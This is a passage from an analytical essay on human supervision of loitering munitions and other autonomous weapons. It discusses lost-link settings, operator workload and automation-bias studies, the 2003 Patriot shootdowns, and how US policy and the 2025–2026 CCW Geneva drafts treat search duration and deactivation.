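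In the timing example, the drone's alert removes the five seconds spent noticing, so a veto needs 27 seconds. A 15-second window would close while the supervisor was still looking at the picture, and a 30-second window would leave three seconds to spare. If the picture never arrives, the supervisor has no reason to object, and the drone treats the silence as consent. Designers could reduce this danger by starting the window only after the supervisor's screen confirms it has received the picture.

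Group commands suit changes that affect many weapons at once, such as a ceasefire. If each of 20 drones has a 95% chance of receiving the command, the chance that all 20 receive it is only 36%. Sending it three times would raise that chance to more than 99% if the attempts were independent, but a jammer that blocks the first attempt will probably block the others too. The supervisor therefore needs an acknowledgement from each drone. For a local change, such as a clinic that opens during the search, stopping every drone in the theatre would be wasteful, and commanders might hesitate to do it. The command could instead be addressed to every weapon whose search area includes the clinic, so that no officer has to work out which drones those are.

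### When the link fails

A drone that loses contact has to follow instructions its designers or users gave it beforehand. This lost-link behaviour usually takes one of four forms.

The drone may continue its attack when jamming cuts its link to the supervisor. Jamming then does not protect the enemy's tanks, and it stops a supervisor's veto or news of a ceasefire from reaching the drone. It can also endanger the enemy's own civilians, because it cuts off the one person who might have seen refugees arriving near the tanks.

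The drone may **hold**, meaning it keeps flying but does not attack until contact returns. This works well for short interruptions. During a long one, the drone uses fuel and gives the enemy more time to shoot it down, and it needs another instruction when fuel runs low.

The weapon may **return** to a set place. The owner gets it back if it can land, but many loitering munitions cannot. The route may take a live warhead over friendly troops or a town, and a drone that navigates by satellite may not find its way if the enemy is also interfering with satellite signals.

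The drone may also **deactivate**, which is the surest way to prevent an outdated strike if the mechanism works. The attacker loses the munition, and the falling wreck may still injure someone or leave explosives for people to find later. If the enemy learns of the setting, they can use a jammer as a cheap defence against every drone of that type.

Users can combine these instructions. For example, a drone might hold for ten minutes, then fly to an empty area and deactivate. Users can also decide whether the drone may attack separately from where it flies, so an army that wants to keep its drones can let them go on searching and recording during an interruption but forbid them to strike. Over a town, the "continue" setting seems hard to justify unless the users could have justified the whole search without any supervision.

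The war in Ukraine, however, has created military pressure for drones that can finish an attack without a link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes how Ukrainian makers have added autonomous functions to small attack drones because jamming so often cuts that link. In a common design, the pilot picks a target and software flies the last stretch. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

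Such a large improvement gives makers a clear reason to pursue autonomy. The drone is still not an AWS, and the last stretch is short. But nobody can call the drone back once the link has gone, and the hit rates do not measure how often a pilot would have wanted to. The design also solves much of the engineering problem of building a drone that chooses its own target. Jamming is the reason for making the last stretch autonomous, and if makers add software that recognises vehicles, it could also become a reason to let the drone search without a supervisor.

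Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, through which the pilot keeps full video and control. The fibre limits the range and can snag or break, so it would not suit a 100-square-mile search. On shorter flights, however, the pilot can still call off the attack, which weakens the claim that jamming leaves an army no choice but to use autonomous weapons.

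### How many weapons one person can supervise

A link is useful only if the supervisor has time for each weapon. Engineers estimate the number of vehicles that one person can handle, the "fan-out", from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to put it right:

FO = NT / IT + 1.

If a supervisor can leave each drone alone for 30 minutes and then has to spend two minutes on it, the formula gives 16 drones. Cummings and Mitchell argue that this is too optimistic, because vehicles also have to wait. The operator may be busy with another vehicle or may not have noticed the problem. They add the waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

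FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With four minutes of waiting, the predicted capacity falls from 16 drones to six. Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated design with a veto, the cut was 36%. They present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones a person could really control.

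The formula probably overestimates what the supervisor of an AWS can do. It assumes that a vehicle's performance visibly declines when it needs help, as when an engine fails or the drone strays off course. A drone with an outdated plan still flies well and finds tanks, and the supervisor's screen may look the same as it would if the plan were still sound.

The experiments most similar to recalling a weapon come from the Tomahawk programme. The US Navy wanted controllers to redirect missiles in flight, and Cummings and Guerlain note that it expected to launch as many as 128 in a single strike. In their main experiment, 42 Navy personnel each used a two-screen simulator to monitor 8, 12 or 16 missiles and send some to urgent new targets. They also had secondary tasks of varying complexity. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of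 the situation. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. Performance also fell markedly once people were busy more than about 70% of the time.

*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes tests in which 42 Navy personnel received questions from superiors by text chat. The instructions ranked chat as the least important task, yet many participants answered every message before dealing with an urgent retargeting. Those still answering messages ten seconds after an alert tended to score lower overall. The correlation was modest (−0.29), accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and Cummings treats the analysis as exploratory. It is still a warning for the recall chain, because the message that a clinic has opened may arrive in the same chat window as twenty routine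 questions.

The finding about awareness is less certain than the one about performance. In the 2004 paper, Cummings found no significant link between workload and awareness, and suspected that the questions were too crude to detect one.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compare these results with other studies. They put the limit for one operator at 12 Tomahawks that fly themselves, or about five armed drones on a mission against air defences. Another team suggested that one person could control eight "wide area search munitions", which are much like the loitering drones in this problem. That team assumed the munitions would detect targets and divide up the work without help, which no fielded system could do at the time. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that the numbers are hard to compare because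 each study used a different definition of control.

One person can supervise many more machines by directing them as a group instead of individually. In field exercises for a US defence research programme, which Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues analysed, one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots. Body sensors suggested that the supervisor's workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions succeeded. The supervisor gave the swarm general tasks, such as surveying a building, and did not check each robot's decisions. That level of supervision would be enough to call off a whole AWS swarm at a ceasefire, but not to notice that one drone out of a hundred was about to dive on a tank beside a bus.

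The ICRC lists swarms among the developments that could weaken existing limits on AWS. The timing example supports this concern where each strike needs its own review. If 100 drones each find one possible target an hour and each review takes 20 seconds, the reviews will fill 33 minutes of every hour. This stays below the 70% threshold only if the targets appear at even intervals. If ten drones reach the same column of vehicles together, the supervisor will not open the last picture for three minutes, long after a 30-second veto window has closed.

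### Automation bias

Even a supervisor with enough time may agree with the machine too readily. This tendency, known as automation bias, matters a great deal when a plan is out of date, because the supervisor is there to supply facts the machine lacks.

Cummings and Guerlain tested this situation in a smaller experiment. They gave 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and asked them to choose one for a new target. Each student did the task once with a computer's ranking of the options and once without. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

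The ranking made people significantly faster, whether or not it was right. It did not make them more accurate overall. Those who received the wrong recommendation gave significantly more wrong answers than those who received the right one, even though they had the newer information in front of them and had passed a quiz on how to read the table. Cummings and Guerlain responded by leaving recommendations out of the next version. The computer would list the missiles that could reach the target, and the controller would choose one.

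The participants were students working on paper, with no lives at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a military crew, though its direction probably does. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment with armed drones in which operators had to approve each plan. Because the proposals were usually correct, they grew used to accepting them, and at higher levels of automation they attacked more objects that were not targets. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interface design contributes to the problem even among highly trained users such as pilots.

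Experience with AI seems to help people judge how far to rely on it, but the improvement isn't steady. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short course for supervisors could therefore do harm if it teaches what the software can do without showing enough of its mistakes.

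Researchers disagree about whether it works better for operators to approve each action or only to veto the ones they object to. In experiments with up to four drones, which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues summarise, approval gave people better awareness, better scores and more trust in the system. Cummings and Mitchell found that a veto could improve performance when there were many tasks to schedule, because operators who had to approve everything became overloaded. A missed veto in scheduling wastes time, but in a strike it may lead to deaths, so the results support requiring approval wherever there are few enough targets for someone to look at each one.

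People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Boulanin and colleagues cite this as a case of under-trust, in which operators disregard relevant information from the system. More human control would not have prevented that mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Patriot can fire in a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, or in an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

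The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's identification device, which should have answered the Patriot's signal, was not working, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

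The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, and they fired. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

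Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe the shootdowns differently, saying that the system was about to fire and the operators had roughly 15 seconds to veto. The British summary states that the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, and it is the better source for that case because the inquiry had access to witnesses and wreckage. If the crew did launch it, a system designed to require their approval would not have saved the Tornado, because they would have approved.

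The second aircraft was a US Navy F-18. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the incident in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each launch. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then the radar showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found the F-18 instead and destroyed it.

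The standby setting was a simple form of permission, and it failed because the officer did not know or did not remember what lifting it would do. A drone's supervisor could make the same mistake with a "resume" button that restored both the search and the authority to strike. Operators could also have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thinks the board's recommendation relied on hindsight. The crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile, so they had no reason to recall the interceptor.

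The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but none occurred. In that sense, its settings were an outdated plan that no one had revised to account for the large number of friendly aircraft.

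The board recommended more operator oversight and control. An Army briefing went further and advised crews to run the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley reports that the Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications and trained them on incidents like these, but has not substantially lengthened unit training.

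### Whether supervision is only nominal

Hawley doubts that better training would be enough. People are poor at staying alert for long periods and at maintaining the broad awareness they need to decide whether to intervene. Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and complains that officials believe human control requires little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". On this view, giving a supervisor 15 seconds to overrule a computer mainly ensures that there is someone to blame if the computer makes a mistake.

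The usual reply is that the Patriot is an extreme case, since its crews have a minute or less to act and face missiles that may kill them. The supervisor of a loitering drone may have hours, and supervising a few drones is well within the limits found in the experiments. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that operators with a light workload performed well whatever kind of computer support they had. The ICRC acknowledges that armed forces already supervise almost all their AWS in real time.

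Many of these weapons are guns and launchers that stop incoming missiles or rockets. A person can't usefully review each shot from a system that protects a vehicle against rockets. But the crew can switch the system off when the surroundings make it dangerous to use, for example when friendly infantry walk alongside, as Boulanin and colleagues describe. So supervision can be real even when the weapon fires too fast for a person to review each shot, if the supervisor's task is to decide when the weapon may be active. It becomes nominal when an army relies on the supervisor to catch individual mistakes in less time than a person needs to understand them.

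A long interval gives the supervisor more time to judge a change but makes them less likely to notice it. After the Patriot shootdowns, the general who ran the Army's air-defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A drone on a day-long search could put its supervisor in a similar position. Devitt accordingly counts very slow operations, along with very fast ones and swarms, as a problem for human responsibility.

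The best response is probably to stop relying on unbroken attention. A supervisor who reviews the plan every half hour, while a colleague gathers news from other units in between, has a definite task that a tired person can still do. Devitt suggests preparing people in simulators that slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones, so that they can work through the likely decisions beforehand and record them in a directive for the weapon. This rehearsal could shorten the 20 seconds of judgment in the timing example, but it would not help with a change that nobody had imagined. Devitt proposes it without a trial.

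The experiments cover only part of the supervisor's job. In the Tomahawk tests, a clear alert announced each new target, and participants had to choose a missile for it. They did not have to discover for themselves that the reason for an attack had disappeared. The Patriot cases involve crews under threat who had seconds to act, and the swarm exercises involved robots without live weapons. None of this measures how often a supervisor, ten hours into a quiet search, would notice refugees on a road and stop the right drone in time. An army could measure this by flying unarmed drones over an exercise area, sending in actors at unannounced hours, and counting how many of the simulated strikes the supervisors stopped.

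## Rules that states have adopted or proposed

The main American policy on autonomous weapons and the drafts from the UN talks in Geneva contain rules that affect the time between plan and strike, but neither limits the hours a weapon may search or specifies how often a supervisor must check on it. The clearest rule is in the American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires testing to show that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

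The original directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), mentioned only time. The Department added geographic area in the current version, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates to January 2023. Without that addition, a drone could stay within a 24-hour limit while following a tank far outside the area its users had studied.

The clause limits the weapon to what its users intend, so it permits a 24-hour search if the commander wants one. It is less clear how the clause applies if those intentions change during the search. Suppose the commander hears of a ceasefire at noon and no longer wants the drone to strike. If the rule refers to current intentions, a drone that can't receive messages breaks it from noon onwards. But the directive enforces the rule through tests before the weapon enters service, so the rule more plausibly refers to the limits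 that users set when they activate the weapon.

The directive also makes unsupervised weapons harder to approve. Senior officials must normally review an AWS before development and again before it enters service. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, but a loitering munition without a data link would not qualify. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

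This policy, including its clause on time and area, may already have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before then. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to tighten its definitions.

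Other governments have been less specific about time. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires human involvement suited to the context, but allows people to provide it by setting a weapon's operating limits beforehand. China told the Geneva talks in 2022 that an unacceptable autonomous weapon has five features, including that nobody can terminate it once it has started. Another is the ability to learn and expand its own functions beyond what people expect. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, so a drone that nobody can recall would be acceptable if it does not learn.

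### How the Geneva wording developed

The Geneva talks take place in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which includes the 1996 mine rules. The convention has 128 parties, and they decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

In 2020 the group's chair noted that human judgment had to be reasonably close in time to an attack. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that by 2023 the group was calling for limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of an operation. A limit on duration does not ensure that the human judgment is recent. A drone launched on Wednesday could strike within the hour but still rely on an assessment of the area that staff made on Monday.

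The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked states in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's working draft of 18 December, leaves room for control beforehand. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take, several of which concern the interval:

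| Subject | Measure in the December 2025 draft | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Limit or otherwise restrict it | The number of hours, and how old the plan may be at launch |
| Area | Limit it, and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter | The size of the area and how many people live there |
| Engagements | Limit how many the weapon can undertake autonomously | How many weapons to launch |
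| Mission parameters | Prevent the weapon from changing them significantly without human intervention | How broad they are at launch |
| Deactivation | Make timely deactivation possible "and/or" build in a mechanism that disables or destroys the weapon | Whether the weapon needs a data link |

The clause on mission parameters bars a drone from extending its own search or adding trucks to a target profile for tanks without human intervention, but it doesn't keep the plan up to date. A drone without a communications link can't get that intervention, so its parameters stay as they were at launch even if the facts behind them have changed. The clause shouldn't prevent the drone from breaking off an attack when it detects civilians, provided that its users included withdrawal in the original instructions.

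The draft uses "should" for all these measures, but a separate paragraph prohibits the use of an AWS if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. For a long search, this prohibition matters more than the list of measures, because a commander could set a time limit, a perimeter and a cap of one strike for a drone over a busy town and still be unable to anticipate who would be near the tank.

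### What "and/or" allows a state to leave out

The deactivation clause says "and/or", so a state can satisfy it by giving the weapon a stop command, building in a mechanism such as a timer, or doing both. Because either one is enough, the clause requires no more than it would if it said "or".

The draft lets a state use a timer without a data link. If a ceasefire begins at noon and the timer runs until the next morning, the drone may strike a tank at 15:01 and still comply. A state can also choose the stop command alone. Its operator can then react to the ceasefire, but if the enemy jams the link, the draft doesn't require the drone to stop. The draft also sets no deadline for the mechanism and no maximum failure rate. The 1996 mine rules set both for scattered anti-personnel mines and require two mechanisms.

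Replacing "and/or" with "and" would close both gaps but rule out some weapons that are safe without a link. A munition that searches an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes, for example, probably needs only a timer. A better clause might require both by default and let a state omit the link only if the search is short or no civilians are likely to be present, so that the exception depends on how likely the plan is to go out of date.

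### The changes made in 2026

The chair issued a new rolling text on 5 June and included it in the draft final report in July, as the chair explained in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the July draft as a basis for treaty talks. The draft kept the ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, and kept detailed measures on human control, but it no longer restricted autonomous weapon systems to military objectives by nature. The December wording was "military objects", which is looser, but the ICRC reads it as having the same meaning.

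Removing the restriction makes it easier to use an AWS against targets that can lose their military status during a search, such as a civilian bus temporarily carrying soldiers. Under the restriction, a state should not have sent an AWS to look for such a bus. Without it, the state has to rely on the other limits and on existing law.

At the final session, which began on 31 August, delegations argued about this problem more directly. According to the United Nations transcript of that discussion, the chair reported that they still disagreed about whether to add precautions for protected people and objects whose status might change. On 3 September, according to that day's transcript, the chair circulated another revision that brought one of the control measures close to the language of the 2023 report. It also used "material" throughout in place of words such as "substantially", which the chair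 considered too ambiguous. The meaning of "material" is still open to argument. For example, a ten-minute extension of a 24-hour search might seem immaterial, but it would matter if a ceasefire began during those ten minutes.

On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated its interpretation of the text. According to the United Nations transcript, it understood the clause on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. It added that the references to control and human judgment did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. This interpretation does not bind other states, but it shows how a government could accept the text and still launch a drone that it can't contact.

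The chair also explained that the text covers a weapon if people specify a category of targets and the weapon selects which objects in that category to engage. The chair distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the people planning the attack have identified. This appears to leave a gap, because a drone searching for any enemy tank would be covered, but one sent to find a particular battalion's tanks might not be, even if both search for 24 hours. Civilians could arrive near the tanks just as easily in either case.

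The group adopted the report by consensus that evening. It asked the CCW's review conference in November to endorse the agreed elements and decide how the work should continue. The chair called the result monumental. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, records Austria's complaint that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

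### The limits that the ICRC wants in a treaty

In its August paper, the ICRC proposed two additions. One would prohibit autonomous weapon systems that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restore the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. Both additions address the targets whose status changes fastest.

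Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for limits on the duration, area and scale of use, for restricting AWS to situations where civilians are absent, and for human supervision that allows timely intervention. Together these proposals cover most of the ways a plan can go out of date. Only supervision would let a drone's users respond to a ceasefire that nobody expected at launch. But the ICRC has also accepted built-in deactivation where monitoring isn't possible, and for such weapons the other limits would have to compensate for the lack of monitoring.

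### The case for binding rules

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, with support from a group of African states, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW parties among them.

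Austria argued that without common rules, states would develop many different national approaches and interpretations that could undermine the law. The interval between planning and strike is a good example of this risk. Britain accepts limits set beforehand, the United States refers to the commander's intentions, and the ICRC wants supervision, so one army could routinely allow a 24-hour search that another would consider unacceptable.

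Pakistan made the more practical argument that people can judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful only if the weapon behaves predictably and reliably, and that investigators can afterwards establish what happened only if its actions are traceable and explainable. This is persuasive about the weapon, but the surroundings have to be predictable too, because a reliable drone can still reach a road that has filled with refugees since the attack was planned.

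### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that the law of armed conflict already applies in full to these weapons, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It regarded human control as important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Russia had also objected in the expert group that terms such as predictability and explainability were undefined, and had offered to work on definitions.

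The United States argued that several draft paragraphs misstated the law or went beyond the group's mandate. It said the ban on effects that people can't anticipate and limit was unclear, and it saw no reason to prohibit conduct that is already prohibited. Varella reports that in March it had also rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

Some of these objections are reasonable. If a text meant to restate existing law uses slightly different words, lawyers may later argue that it created new duties or weakened old ones. A fixed time limit of two hours, for example, would be too strict for an attack in mid-ocean and too lax for one beside a market.

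The claim that existing law is enough is much weaker for the interval before a strike than for a weapon that can't tell tanks from buses. Lawyers agree that the law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but they still disagree about when an AWS attack begins and whether anyone must keep watching. The Geneva measures would not settle either question, but they would at least make a state explain why its weapon has no time limit or no means of stopping, which a commander can do before the launch.

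### What the November 2026 conference decided

Jurist reports that the review conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. The conference did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

About 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

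The decision leaves open what any future rule on the interval would require and how binding it would be. The group could require a link as well as a timer, restore the limit on targets or weaken the measures further. Until states adopt a binding rule, commanders have to follow existing law and national policy.

### A 24-hour search without a data link

Suppose an army wants to send a loitering munition to look for tanks. It will search 100 square miles for up to 24 hours, and a tested timer will then disable it. It has no data link, so nobody can recall it. The army is considering two places to use it, an empty desert and farmland that includes a town.

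| Text | Over the desert | Over the town |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Allowed after senior review | The clause on time and area permits it, but the law of armed conflict may not |
| December 2025 rolling text | Allowed | Probably prohibited, because nobody could anticipate and limit the effects for a whole day |
| July 2026 draft report | Allowed | Probably prohibited, for the same reason |
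| September 2026 final report | Allowed on Türkiye's reading | The report creates no binding rule, so existing law decides |
| ICRC's treaty proposals | Perhaps allowed, if the time limit is justified and civilians stay away | Prohibited |
| November 2026 conference decision | No new rule | No new rule |

Without the timer, the munition would fail the American test because it could neither end its search on time nor get instructions from an operator. It would also lack both safeguards in the December deactivation clause.

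Some of these rules also restrict the type of target. If the army sent the munition to look for trucks carrying soldiers, the ICRC's proposals would prohibit the attack even over the desert. The December draft would too, if the ICRC's reading of "military objects" is correct. The July draft had dropped that restriction, and the American clause on time and area never contained one.

None of the texts would help much if a ceasefire began six hours into the desert search. The munition would still be inside its area, within its time limit and searching for the right kind of target, and the side that launched it would have no way to stop it for the next 18 hours.
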